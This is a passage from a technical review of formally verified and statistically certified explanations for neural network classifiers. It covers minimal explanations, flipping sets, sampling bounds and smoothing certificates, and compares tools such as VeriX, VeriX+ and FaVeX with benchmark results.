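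At the other extreme, a minimal explanation may contain the whole image, which means that changing any single pixel by at most ε can flip the class. This would be a sign of extreme fragility. But the program also returns the whole image if the verifier answers "unknown" to every query, and then the result carries no information about the network. An assessor can distinguish the two cases by asking for a counterexample for each marked pixel, since a successful check that a pixel must stay fixed produces an altered image with a different output.

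Between the extremes, a small change in ε can change which explanations are minimal. At ε = 0.78, the example network has a counterexample when all three inputs are free, with a margin of about −0.04. Fixing any one input removes the counterexample. With x3 held at 1, the smallest margin is 1.6 − 2·0.78 = 0.04. So {x1}, {x2} and {x3} are all minimal explanations, and the order x1, x2, x3 returns the same explanation as the gradient. At ε = 0.8, fixing x3 is no longer enough, and only {x1} and {x2} remain.

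This and a two-input function in their own paper both contradict Huang and Marques-Silva's remark that the number of minimal explanations never falls as ε grows. However, a set that is sound at one ε is sound at every smaller ε. An explanation is therefore incomplete without its ε. Choosing a realistic ε, or a different perturbation set, is a separate problem.

### Minimal, minimum and unique

Both full-range explanations of the example network have one feature, which hides an important distinction. The admissions classifier shows it better. Shih and colleagues print its decision for each of the 16 possible students, and for the student with all four attributes these decisions imply three minimal explanations:

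- work experience and good grades
- first application, passed exam and good grades
- work experience, first application and passed exam

None of the three has a redundant attribute, but only the pair is a minimum explanation, the smallest that exists. The deletion algorithm may return any of the three, depending on the order in which it tests attributes. It guarantees that no attribute can be dropped from the set it returns, but a quite different set elsewhere in the image may be much smaller. Even a minimum explanation need not be unique, as {x1} and {x2} show.

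*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* avoids choosing arbitrarily among minimal explanations by joining them all with "or". It defines the result as the complete reason for the decision, which is unique up to logical equivalence. For the example network with full-range changes, the complete reason is "x1 = 1 or x2 = 1". For an image, it may be far too long to write down.

An input can have more than one explanation, which also limits what an assessor can conclude about the pixels outside the one returned. Wu calls these pixels "irrelevant". If the program returns {x2}, x1 is irrelevant in this sense, even though {x1} is also an explanation. A grass pixel outside the marked region can vary safely while the marked pixels stay fixed, but it may matter a great deal once a marked pixel changes.

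### Sets that can flip the output

A flipping set is a set of features that can change the class when they vary within the limits and all other features stay fixed. A minimal flipping set is also called a contrastive explanation, and *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) interprets the same sets as necessary reasons. In the example network with full-range changes, the only minimal flipping set is {x1, x2}, because changing either input alone does not flip the class but lowering both to 0 does.

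Flipping sets and sound explanations determine each other. A sound explanation must contain at least one feature from every flipping set, since otherwise all the features in some flipping set would be free and the class could change. Conversely, any set that contains a feature from every flipping set is a sound explanation, because the free features cannot include a whole flipping set. A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares a feature with every member of the collection. The minimal sound explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and the minimal flipping sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sound explanations. For example, the minimal sets that hit {x1, x2} are {x1} and {x2}, and the only minimal set that hits both of those is {x1, x2}. For the student with all four attributes, the minimal flipping sets are all the pairs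 except first application and exam.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the result to earlier work by Reiter on diagnosing faults, and Huang and Marques-Silva prove that it also holds within a distance ε. It follows that a feature occurs in some minimal explanation exactly when it occurs in some minimal flipping set. With full-range changes, x3 occurs in no minimal set of either kind. This is a stronger finding than its absence from one explanation, because it means every minimal explanation of this output leaves x3 free.

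A flipping set shows only that some new values of its features change the class. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger kind of explanation, in which setting certain features to specific new values guarantees the change even when other features vary. In the example network, setting x1 and x2 to 0 guarantees class B for every x3, because the margin is then at most −0.4.

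### The cost of the smallest explanation

Hitting sets also give a method for finding a minimum explanation. The program starts with an empty list of flipping sets. It computes the smallest set of features that hits everything on the list, fixes those features, and uses the verifier to check whether the class can still change. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds the features that changed to the list as a new flipping set and repeats. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, the fixed features are a minimum explanation, because no smaller set hits even the flipping sets found so far.

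On the example network, the first candidate is the empty set, and the verifier might return (0, 0, 0), which adds {x1, x2, x3} to the list. The next candidate could be {x3}. The verifier refutes it with (0, 0, 1), which adds {x1, x2}. The set {x1} is then a smallest one that hits both sets in the list, and the verifier proves it sound on the third query.

Three queries are few, but in the worst case the number needed to find a minimum explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev and colleagues contrast this with the deletion algorithm, which needs only one query per feature. Finding a minimum explanation is hard for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. The extra difficulty comes from having to decide whether there is a set of at most k features that, when fixed, keeps the class the same for every allowed input. Even with instant answers to every robustness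 query, the search would not be easy in general.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 units. On hepatitis records with 19 features, a minimal explanation took 0.06 seconds and contained 11.4 features on average, while a minimum explanation took 2.9 seconds and contained 9.4. For three other datasets, the search for minimum explanations did not finish all the records within half an hour. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, a minimal explanation took about 53 seconds, and no search for a minimum explanation finished within an hour. They concluded that the advantage of minimum explanations was questionable. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also settle for minimal explanations because of the computation that minimum ones require.

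*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. In such a network, a program can calculate how far each feature alone could lower the score, rank the features by this amount, and free the least damaging ones first. The number of queries needed to find a minimum explanation then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The method requires the losses to add up, which they do not in the example network, where freeing x1 or x2 alone does not lower the margin but freeing both lowers it by 1. Image networks combine pixels in the same way, so the method does not apply to them.

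### The word "explanation"

A sound explanation does not show what happened inside the network, which someone who asks why it chose a class may want to know. The set {x2} does not describe h1 or the duplicate units h2 and h3. If an engineer replaced 0.8·h2 − 0.7·h3 with 0.1·h2, the network would compute the same function and so have the same sound explanations.

Shih and colleagues deliberately define explanations on the function from inputs to decisions, independently of how the classifier implements it. This suits an assessor who is concerned with what the landing aid will output, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to repair the network. In practice, explanations can still depend on the implementation. With interval bounds and the order x3, x1, x2, the explanation is {x2, x3} for the original example network but {x2} for the simplified one, because the simplified network has no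 duplicate units to loosen the bound.

A sound explanation also may not identify a unique cause. At (1, 1, 1), x1 and x2 are each enough to keep h1 inactive, so neither can be singled out as the feature that produced class A. Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave each a score of 0.5. The complete reason is more precise because it shows that either feature is enough, but a program that returns a single minimal explanation doesn't show that the other feature would also have been enough.

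A sound explanation may still be unclear to a human reader. On the handwritten digits, Ignatiev and colleagues first tested pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The explanations consisted mostly of pixels near the bottom of the image, because those were tested last. They admit that such explanations are logically correct but may not satisfy users, as they give no reasonable hint of why the network chose the digit. Their remedy is to change the order, for example by testing pixels far from the centre first, or dark pixels before light ones. Even then, the marked pixels for a "1" did not follow its outline, because the network had to tell 1 from 3, and some pixels outside the "1" had to stay dark to rule out a 3.

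Changing the order makes the pictures more sensible, but it also gives the applicant some control over them. If the program tests the grass first, the grass has the best chance of staying free. The resulting picture is still sound, so an assessor also needs to know the order. Testing the grass first can't always free it, which helps the assessor. If a complete verifier still keeps a grass pixel fixed in that order, the output can change while the whole runway stays the same.

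The size of explanations is a harder problem to fix. The digit explanations contained 64 per cent of the pixels on average. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) accepts that explanations may be too large for human decision makers to take in, and that computing the smallest ones is not a realistic solution. One response is to require a high probability instead of certainty, which permits smaller explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) call interpretability subjective and use shortness as a proxy for it.

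The strongest reply is that people can look at a heuristic explanation while a verifier checks whether it is sound. Ignatiev and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the methods used to compute sound explanations can also check a heuristic one and remove any redundant features. An engineer can take the region that a saliency map highlights, fix those pixels and query the verifier once. The gradient's choice of x3 in the example network would fail this check, and the engineer could see from the counterexample which inputs the map left out.

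## Explanations with statistical guarantees

A sound explanation has to hold for every allowed input, so a single unusual counterexample can force it to include another pixel. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that critics often find this condition too strict. The usual relaxation still fixes a set of features, but requires only that the class stay the same with a stated probability. A program can check this by running the network many times, even when the network is far too large for a verifier.

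### Probabilistic sufficient sets

Let D be a probability distribution over inputs. A set S is a probabilistic sufficient set at threshold τ if

P( y(x′) = y(x) ) ≥ τ,

where x′ has the same values as x on the features in S and takes its other features from D. If every feature has finitely many values and D can produce every combination of them, τ = 1 gives the full-range sound explanation again.

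The probability is undefined until the distribution D is specified. According to *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022), a paper on naive Bayes classifiers, one line of work assumes that all inputs are equally likely, while another uses the distribution of the data. The precision of an Anchors rule is the same kind of probability, where D is the distribution produced by the program's procedure for altering inputs.

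The example network assigns class A to the input (1, 1, 1) and assigns class B to any input with x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5 − 0.1·x3. The table gives the probability that the class stays A under three distributions. In all three, x3 is uniform on [0, 1] unless it is fixed.

| Fixed inputs | x1 and x2 independent, uniform on [0, 1] | x1 = x2, uniform on [0, 1] | x1 and x2 independent, uniform on [0, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
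| none | 0.898 | 0.775 | 0.593 |
| x3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.92 in the first column is the precision of the Anchors rule "x3 = 1" from earlier. The empty set's precision is just below the threshold of 0.9, so {x3} is a minimal explanation despite its counterexample. The sound explanation {x1} is just as short, but a program that checks only the threshold may return {x3}. In the second column each input has the same range as before, and {x3} fails only because x1 and x2 now vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually vary together too, so a test with independent random pixels can overstate an explanation's precision.

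Probabilities also weaken the deletion algorithm. In the sound case, freeing a feature can only add counterexamples. A probability is an average, so freeing a feature can raise or lower it. Suppose the input is (0.3, 0.3, 1), which has class A with a margin of 0.2, the threshold is 0.88, and the inputs are independent on [0, 1]. The algorithm frees x3, because fixing x1 = x2 = 0.3 guarantees class A. It then keeps both x1 and x2, because fixing only one of them lowers the probability of class A to 0.85. Fixing nothing gives a probability of 0.898, so the empty set passes, but the algorithm never tests it.

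Exact probabilities are also harder to compute. Proving soundness only requires ruling out counterexamples, whereas computing an exact probability requires measuring how much of the input space they fill. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* reports that the problem is hard for NP^PP, a class that combines searching with counting, and describes exact computation as unlikely to be practical. Some researchers train a decision tree to imitate the classifier and then explain the tree. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) cautions that learning a tree may not be enough for logically sound explanations.

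### How many samples a bound needs

Sampling avoids the exact calculation. Suppose a program fixes the features in S, draws N independent inputs from D, and never sees the class change. If the true failure probability were above p, a run without failures would have a probability below (1 − p)ᴺ. The applicant can therefore claim a failure probability of at most p, with confidence 1 − α, once

N ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

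For p equal to one in a million and 99.9 per cent confidence, N is about 6.9 million, which takes just under two hours at 1,000 images per second. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 9.2 million samples for the same claim. The method's main advantage is that the number of samples does not depend on how many pixels the image has or how many units the network has. However, the number grows in proportion to 1/p, so a bound a thousand times lower needs a thousand times as many samples.

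The samples have to be independent, and consecutive frames from one landing approach are not. The final set also has to be tested on new samples, because a program that tries thousands of candidate sets and keeps one that passed may have kept one that passed by chance.

A bound can be correct without covering the failures that matter. Suppose a network misreads a 48 by 48 pixel traffic sign whenever all 30 pixels in one 5 by 6 block are darker than half brightness. If D makes every pixel independent and uniform, a sample has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, of causing this failure, so 6.9 million samples would almost certainly not include it. A dark sticker over the block causes it every time. The bound of one in a million is still true for samples from D, but it gives no protection against a vandal's sticker or a shadow.

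Wu describes a medical case in which an explanation attributes a diagnosis entirely to a patient's skin lesions, although patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses. If one skin tone made up 4 per cent of the samples, the diagnosis could change for every patient in that group and the explanation would still pass at a threshold of 0.95. Bassan and colleagues similarly note that, in their additive networks, sampling can make one feature's contribution look always positive when it actually falls low enough between the samples to flip the class.

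A change in the distribution also undermines the claim. If x1 and x2 were pixel brightnesses and the network moved from daylight to dusk, the last column of the table might apply instead of the first. The probability for {x3} would then fall from 0.92 to 0.68. More samples from the old distribution would not reveal this drop. The explanation {x1} is unaffected because it does not depend on a distribution.

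### Revealing hidden patches

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, applied sampling bounds to the saliency maps of large classifiers. They cut each photograph into 196 patches, kept the highest-scoring quarter visible and blanked out the rest. They then revealed up to r more patches, chosen uniformly from all possible selections, and measured the stability rate, the proportion of selections that left the masked photograph's predicted class unchanged. In one example, a Vision Transformer predicts "loggerhead sea turtle" from the patches that LIME selected, but revealing three more changes the prediction to "coral reef".

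The guarantee concerns the original network's predictions, but it compares them with the prediction for the masked picture, so an explanation can be stable around the wrong class. On the example network at (1, 1, 1), blanking x1 and x2 leaves (0, 0, 1), which is class B. Revealing either or both gives class A. With r = 2, {x3} therefore has a stability rate of 1/4, while {x1} has a rate of 1, so this test separates the two explanations much more clearly than the precision of 0.92 did.

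Jin and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. They used 150 samples per explanation, enough to estimate its stability rate to within 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and every method did better than a random choice of patches. The methods differed less clearly on tweets.

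A tolerance of 0.1 is enough for ranking explanation methods but not for finding a dangerous patch. With a quarter of the 196 patches visible, 147 remain hidden. If revealing one of these always flips the class, the stability rate could still be 0.98, because only about 2 per cent of the selections of up to three patches include it. Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for "hard stability", which requires every selection to preserve the class, but their theorem only limits the share of selections that fail. For up to two patches, sampling is unnecessary because a program can run all 10,879 selections. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical, not adversarial, and may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

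### Smoothed classifiers

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) changes the classifier to obtain a guarantee for every selection within a limit. The smoothed classifier keeps each patch with probability λ, blanks the rest, and averages the original network's class probabilities over the resulting pictures.

If two versions of a photograph differ in d patches, the network receives different pictures only when the random mask keeps at least one of those patches. This happens with probability at most λd, so no class probability can change by more than λd. The class therefore stays the same as long as

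d ≤ (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities before the change.

Xue and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into 64 patches and used a single random number to determine which patches stay visible. Each patch still has probability λ of staying visible, but only 64 different masks can occur. Independent choices would allow 2⁶⁴ masks, too many to average over, and the proof does not require independence. The program evaluates all 64 masks and computes the exact average, so the guarantee involves no sampling error.

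The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier's prediction, so a landing aid that relied on it would have to run 64 passes on every frame. The guarantee also covers only patches that are either shown or blank, so an assessor cannot use it to determine what happens when snow covers the grass.

The guarantee also covers few patches. Since p₁ − p₂ is at most 1, the limit at λ = 1/8 is four patches out of 64. If the guarantee held for every selection of the 48 patches outside a 16-patch explanation, the explanation would be sound when each of those 48 is either shown or blank. Xue and colleagues show that this follows if the limit reaches 24 patches both when adding patches to the explanation and when removing patches from the full photograph. That would require λ to be at most 1/48, and the network would then receive fewer than two patches on average. Accuracy already fell as they lowered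 λ towards 1/16, most sharply for a ResNet.

The true limits may be much wider than the proven ones. When Xue and colleagues searched for counterexamples on 250 photographs, the class often stayed the same after changes to as much as half the picture, though a search can miss counterexamples. Jin and colleagues later found that mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or above, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The formula gives almost no guarantee at those values, so they had to measure the benefit by sampling.

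Another kind of smoothing covers changed pixel values. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, summarise the method, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that the network then chooses most often. If the top class has probability at least p₁ under the noise and the runner-up at most p₂, the smoothed class stays the same for every change smaller than

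R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. This guarantee covers deliberately chosen changes, which a precision threshold does not. The program uses sampling only to estimate p₁ and p₂, so there is a small probability α that the certificate is wrong.

The theorem still holds if the program adds noise only to the free pixels. The result then closely resembles a sound explanation, but with confidence 1 − α instead of proof. However, each choice of free pixels defines a different smoothed classifier, and none of these classifiers is the network the applicant built.

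### Certificates for the map alone

Smoothing can also certify that a saliency map is stable. Earlier certificates, such as the one in *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), bounded a single measure of how far the whole map could change. Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately. They add noise to a photograph 100 times, compute a map each time and mark the top K per cent of pixels in each map. They certify a pixel as important if its probability of being marked is above 0.75, and as unimportant if its probability of being unmarked is above 0.75. They leave all other pixels uncertified.

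With σ = 0.15, the certificates hold with 99.9 per cent confidence for changes of size up to 0.10. A change of 0.10 is very small if it affects the whole picture. It moves each colour value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level when spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 saliency methods with five ImageNet classifiers on 100 photographs. The best balance of results came from RISE, which averages the network's outputs over random masks, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers by fixed rules. RISE needs only forward passes, but with 6,000 masks per map and 100 noisy copies, it needs 600,000 of them for one photograph. When Integrated Gradients was computed at the level of pixels, almost none of the pixels in its maps could be certified, which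 fits the earlier finding that tiny perturbations can rearrange those maps.

The number of samples limits the probability that these certificates can guarantee. When Anani and colleagues raised the required probability from 0.75 to 0.95, every method's certification rate dropped to zero. This was unavoidable because even 100 samples that all agree support a probability of only about 0.933 at 99.9 per cent confidence.

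A certified pixel keeps its place in the smoothed map, but the predicted class may still change, and the pixel may have no influence on it. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, both methods earned high certification rates because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every photograph. In mosaics of four photographs, these maps did no better than chance at locating the photograph that matched the class. Deleting the marked pixels still made the network's confidence drop steeply, probably because the grid-shaped holes themselves disrupted the prediction.

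## Computing sound explanations for image classifiers

The deletion algorithm accounts for the worst case, which sampling can miss, but it needs one verifier query per pixel. Researchers have found ways to use fewer queries, or queries that take less computation or are easier to answer, and programs can now compute sound explanations for image classifiers with 230,000 ReLU units. On networks of that size, an explanation still takes more than an hour per image and includes most of the pixels.

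### VeriX: a heuristic order with a proof for each pixel

VeriX, the system that Wu applied to the taxiway camera, uses a heuristic to order the pixels for the deletion algorithm. It blacks out one pixel at a time and records how far the score of the predicted class falls. It then tests the pixels from least to most sensitive, calling the Marabou verifier once per pixel with a limit of 300 seconds per call. For handwritten digits, it inverts each pixel instead, because blacking out an already black background changes nothing.

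The heuristic only sets the order in which the program tests pixels. The verifier determines whether a pixel stays free, so a misleading score makes the explanation larger but cannot make it unsound.

Wu tested VeriX on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, here reduced to ten classes and 1,024 pixels per image. The table lists the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time to compute it.

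| Method | MNIST: pixels | MNIST: seconds | GTSRB: pixels | GTSRB: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 175 | 357.0 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 | 383.5 | 814 |
| VeriX, incomplete verifier | 330.8 | 106 | 385.2 | 858 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 | 557.7 | 26 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9 | 452.9 | 8 |

VeriX fixes about 23 per cent of the pixels in a digit and 35 per cent in a traffic sign. The digit explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed in 2018 fixed 64 per cent, but they let the free pixels take any value. Much of that difference probably comes from ε, the limit on how much each free pixel can change. In Wu's VeriX experiments, ε was 5 per cent of the brightness range on MNIST digits and 0.5 per cent on GTSRB traffic signs, which is little more than one brightness level out of 255.

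The average MNIST query took less than a quarter of a second, which is fast for an NP-complete problem, but the networks were small. According to De Palma and Urban, methods of this kind could guarantee minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. Explanations for larger networks were sound, but may have included some pixels only because a query timed out.

The explanations also differed between the two tasks. On traffic signs, the explanations for a convolutional network mostly left out pixels outside the sign and covered the arrow of "keep right" or the number 50. On digits, the explanations for a fully connected network included many background pixels that had to stay black, as in the digit explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues. A saliency map that highlights only the digit's strokes leaves these pixels out.

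### The comparison with Anchors

Wu also tested Anchors explanations on 100 images from each dataset, keeping the pixels in each explanation and overlaying the rest with other images from the same dataset. An explanation passed only if no overlay changed the class. After 10 overlays per image, 85 of the MNIST explanations and 72 of the GTSRB ones still passed. After 100 overlays, 52 and 23 did, and after 1,000, 37 and 15 did. The classifier labelled one overlaid "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92 per cent confidence.

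These failures are consistent with what Anchors guarantees. A rule with a precision of 95 per cent holds on all of ten random overlays about 60 per cent of the time, and on all of 100 overlays less than 1 per cent of the time. Many of the tested rules did much better. But the results confirm that an Anchors explanation does not protect against rare backgrounds.

They are much weaker evidence that VeriX is better. Wu's results table lists VeriX at 100 per cent robustness, but this figure comes from the proof for changes within ε, and the paper reports no overlay test of VeriX explanations. An overlay can turn a black pixel white, which is 20 times the change that the proof covers on MNIST and 200 times the change it covers on GTSRB. VeriX explanations fix fewer pixels than Anchors explanations, so many of them might fail the overlay test too. Some of the Anchors explanations that failed it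 may also be sound at the ε that VeriX used.

The comparison of sizes has the same flaw, because a smaller ε shrinks a VeriX explanation but has no effect on an Anchors one. For one MNIST image of a "0", Wu found that every pixel was free at an ε of 1 per cent, so the explanation was empty. A fair comparison would also run the overlays on the VeriX explanations and check each Anchors explanation with one verifier query at the same ε. The difference in running time, a factor of 13 on MNIST and 33 on GTSRB, does not need this correction.

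### What an incomplete verifier costs

The third row of the table shows the results when DeepPoly, which only propagates bounds, replaces Marabou's complete search. The explanations remain sound, but each "unknown" result adds a pixel to the explanation. On MNIST, the average explanation grew by 83 per cent, from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, and the time fell by about 40 per cent. On GTSRB, the explanation grew by only 8 per cent and the time hardly changed.

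Wu attributes the contrast to ε. At 0.5 per cent, bounds alone settle most queries, so a complete search adds little. At 5 per cent, the bounds are often too loose, as they were for x3 in the example network. An applicant who reports explanations from an incomplete verifier at a very small ε may therefore lose little, but the loss becomes large as soon as the perturbation set grows.

### VeriX+: fewer queries and a better order

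VeriX is inefficient in two ways. Its pixel order does not depend on ε, because it is based on blacking out each pixel, a much larger change than the proof allows. It also queries the verifier about every pixel separately, even when hundreds in a row turn out to be free. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) present VeriX+, which addresses both problems.

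To decide which pixels to test first, the program lets a single pixel vary by ε and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It does this for all pixels in parallel, then starts with those that have the highest bounds, because changing them lowers the score least.

To save queries, the program tests pixels in batches. It frees half of the pixels at once and uses the verifier to check whether the class can change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, they all stay free. Otherwise the program halves the batch and tries again. On the example network with the order x3, x1, x2, one query can free x3 and x1 together, and a second query shows that x2 must stay fixed. With a complete verifier, batching gives the same explanation as testing the pixels one at a time in the same order.

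VeriX+ also reduces the computation each query needs. Proving that the predicted class stays the same means comparing it with every other class. VeriX+ starts with the class that had the second-highest score, since it is the most likely to overtake the predicted class, and stops at the first comparison that fails.

The next table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another, for convolutional networks with ε set to 5 per cent on MNIST and 1 per cent on GTSRB.

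| Version | MNIST: pixels | MNIST: seconds | GTSRB: pixels | GTSRB: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 105.7 | 439 | 569.0 | 1,898 |
| + likeliest rival class first | 105.7 | 399 | 569.0 | 1,313 |
| + batches | 105.7 | 46 | 569.0 | 394 |
| + order from bounds | 100.8 | 42 | 355.8 | 251 |

The paper's headline figures are a 90 per cent cut in time on MNIST, mostly from the batches, and a 38 per cent cut in explanation size on GTSRB, entirely from the new order. On MNIST the new order removed only about five pixels. In the earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues speculated that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

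The averages exclude every image for which the explanation was empty. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it leaves out the results an assessor would consider best.

Batches save time only if the explanation is small. If all 1,024 pixels have to stay fixed, the batch method needs 1,535 queries, about 50% more than testing the pixels one at a time. Wu and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm that changes the order as it runs and gives slightly smaller explanations but takes longer. This version needed an average of 211 queries per image for a convolutional network for MNIST. For a similar network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it needed 985 queries for 1,024 pixels, almost as many as testing each pixel individually. The average CIFAR-10 explanation contained about half of the photograph.

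Wu and colleagues ran two experiments on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One transformer estimated an aircraft's position from taxiway images of 1,458 pixels. With ε at 1 per cent, VeriX+ took 378 seconds and marked 91 pixels, compared with 749 seconds and 150 pixels for VeriX. The other transformer classified film reviews as positive or negative. The features were tokens (words or parts of words), and the perturbations moved the tokens' numerical vectors by a distance of up to 0.05. On average, an explanation fixed 15 tokens and took 37 seconds. However, the experiment used only reviews of more than 500 tokens and left out every explanation of 50 tokens or more, so the average of 15 does not describe a typical review. Both transformers also output a single number, which simplifies verification because there are no classes to compare. Wu and colleagues state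 that the method does not yet scale to contemporary large models.

### Explanation size as a warning sign

The size of an explanation can vary with whether the prediction is correct and how the network was trained. On a fully connected MNIST network with ε at 5 per cent, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. Retraining the network on deliberately altered images reduced the average for correct predictions to 128 pixels and raised the share of correctly classified images with an empty explanation from 4 to 52 per cent.

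Images from outside the training data had large explanations too. Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier photographs and traffic signs, cropped and converted to grey. A random photograph had a larger explanation than a random digit 93 per cent of the time, and a random traffic sign did 98 per cent of the time. This is an easy test, because photographs are very unlike digits. Telling the network's right answers from its wrong ones is harder. In the earlier version, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier for this task, using the explanation size and the network's confidence, on samples that were half right and half wrong. It reached 82 per cent accuracy on digits and 73 per cent on traffic signs.

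An engineer could use size this way to find suspicious images in a test set. These methods are too slow for a landing aid to use in flight, since even the fastest takes tens of seconds per image.

### Proofs on a smaller network

VeriX+ reduces the number of queries but still runs each one on the full network. Bassan and colleagues replace the network with a smaller one, called an abstract network, by merging units that behave alike for the given image and perturbation set. A merged unit doesn't reproduce the original values exactly, so the program also computes how large the error can be. The abstract network therefore outputs a range for each class instead of a single score, and this range is guaranteed to contain the original network's score.

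An explanation that the program proves on the abstract network also holds for the original network. Suppose the marked pixels are fixed and, for every allowed change to the others, the abstract network's lowest possible score for the predicted class is above its highest possible score for every other class. The original network's scores lie within these ranges, so the predicted class has the highest score there too.

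If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive for the original network, because the merging error alone may have caused the overlap. In the example network, merging the duplicate units h2 and h3 introduces no error, and interval bounds can then settle the query on x3, as they did for the simplified network earlier. If a cruder merge bounded each unit only between 0 and 1, the margin would range from −0.2 to 1.3, and the proof would fail even though the property holds.

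Bassan and colleagues therefore work in stages. The program starts with a very small abstract network and frees as many pixels as it can. Then it restores some of the merged units and tries to free more pixels. Each new explanation is a subset of the previous one. If the program continues until the abstract and original networks agree, the last explanation is minimal for the original network. The user can stop at any stage and still have a sound explanation, though a larger one than necessary.

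Bassan and colleagues report that this approach produces smaller explanations in less time than earlier verifier-based methods, and that most of the explanation can often be derived from a small fraction of the network. The error bounds hold only around one image, so the abstract network can aid a proof but cannot replace the original network in service.

### FaVeX: reusing work between queries

Consecutive queries in the deletion algorithm usually differ by a single pixel, but VeriX and VeriX+ start each one from scratch. De Palma and Urban built FaVeX, which reuses information from the previous query.

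Among other things, FaVeX keeps the branch-and-bound search tree between queries. It starts each query from the divisions the previous one ended with, on the assumption that similar queries need similar divisions. It discards these divisions if there are too many or, when testing single pixels, if the previous query timed out.

FaVeX also reuses its failed attempts to find a counterexample. Each attempt produces an altered image that comes close to changing the predicted class. The next query starts from that image and varies only the newly freed pixel, which is a far smaller search than varying all the free pixels again.

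Finally, FaVeX limits its use of batches. A batch query gets a tenth of the normal time limit. Once the program has narrowed a batch down to one pixel that it cannot free, it tests all the remaining pixels one at a time, because long runs of free pixels rarely follow.

To measure each change separately, De Palma and Urban ran all the methods on the same verifier. For a fully connected GTSRB network with 100 ReLU units, testing pixels one at a time took 688 seconds per image, and testing them in batches in the style of VeriX+ took 477. Reusing the search tree reduced this to 275 seconds, narrowing the counterexample search reduced it to 55, and going back to single pixels reduced it to 30. The explanations had about 287 pixels with every method.

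The same experiments independently test the orders. On this network, the VeriX order gave explanations of 852 pixels and the VeriX+ order gave 290. FaVeX ranks pixels by a lower bound on the margin instead of the class score, and its order gave 287. On MNIST, the VeriX+ order was slightly better than either version of the FaVeX order. Whether the program uses bounds matters much more than which bound it uses.

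### Unknown pixels

Many queries time out on larger networks, and speed alone does not solve this. De Palma and Urban studied the problem on two convolutional networks, CNN-3 (about 25,000 ReLU units) and CNN-7 (about 230,000). With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard procedure found no counterexample for any pixel on either network, so pixels were marked only because their queries timed out.

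FaVeX therefore divides the pixels into three groups. A pixel is invariant if the verifier proves that it can stay free, a counterexample pixel if freeing it changes the class, and unknown if the verifier reaches no answer. The explanation consists of the counterexample and unknown pixels. Unlike the standard procedure, FaVeX keeps unknown pixels free in later queries. This enlarges the perturbation set, so counterexamples are easier to find and fewer queries reach the limit.

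The table compares the two procedures. The figures are averages over the first ten test images for CNN-3 and only the first three for CNN-7.

| Network and images | ε | Standard: marked pixels | Standard: time | FaVeX groups: counterexample + unknown pixels | FaVeX groups: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 160 + 94 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 2 h 30 min | 210 + 252 | 19 min |
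| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 3 h 59 min | 207 + 249 | 1 h 14 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7 h 5 min | 467 + 266 | 1 h 49 min |

The new explanations are at most 3 per cent larger than the standard ones and take between an eighth and a third of the time to compute. Most of the marked pixels now come with a concrete altered image that the network classifies differently. On one MNIST digit, the pixels with these counterexamples pointed to a recognisable change into another digit, while the standard explanation was a large, shapeless patch.

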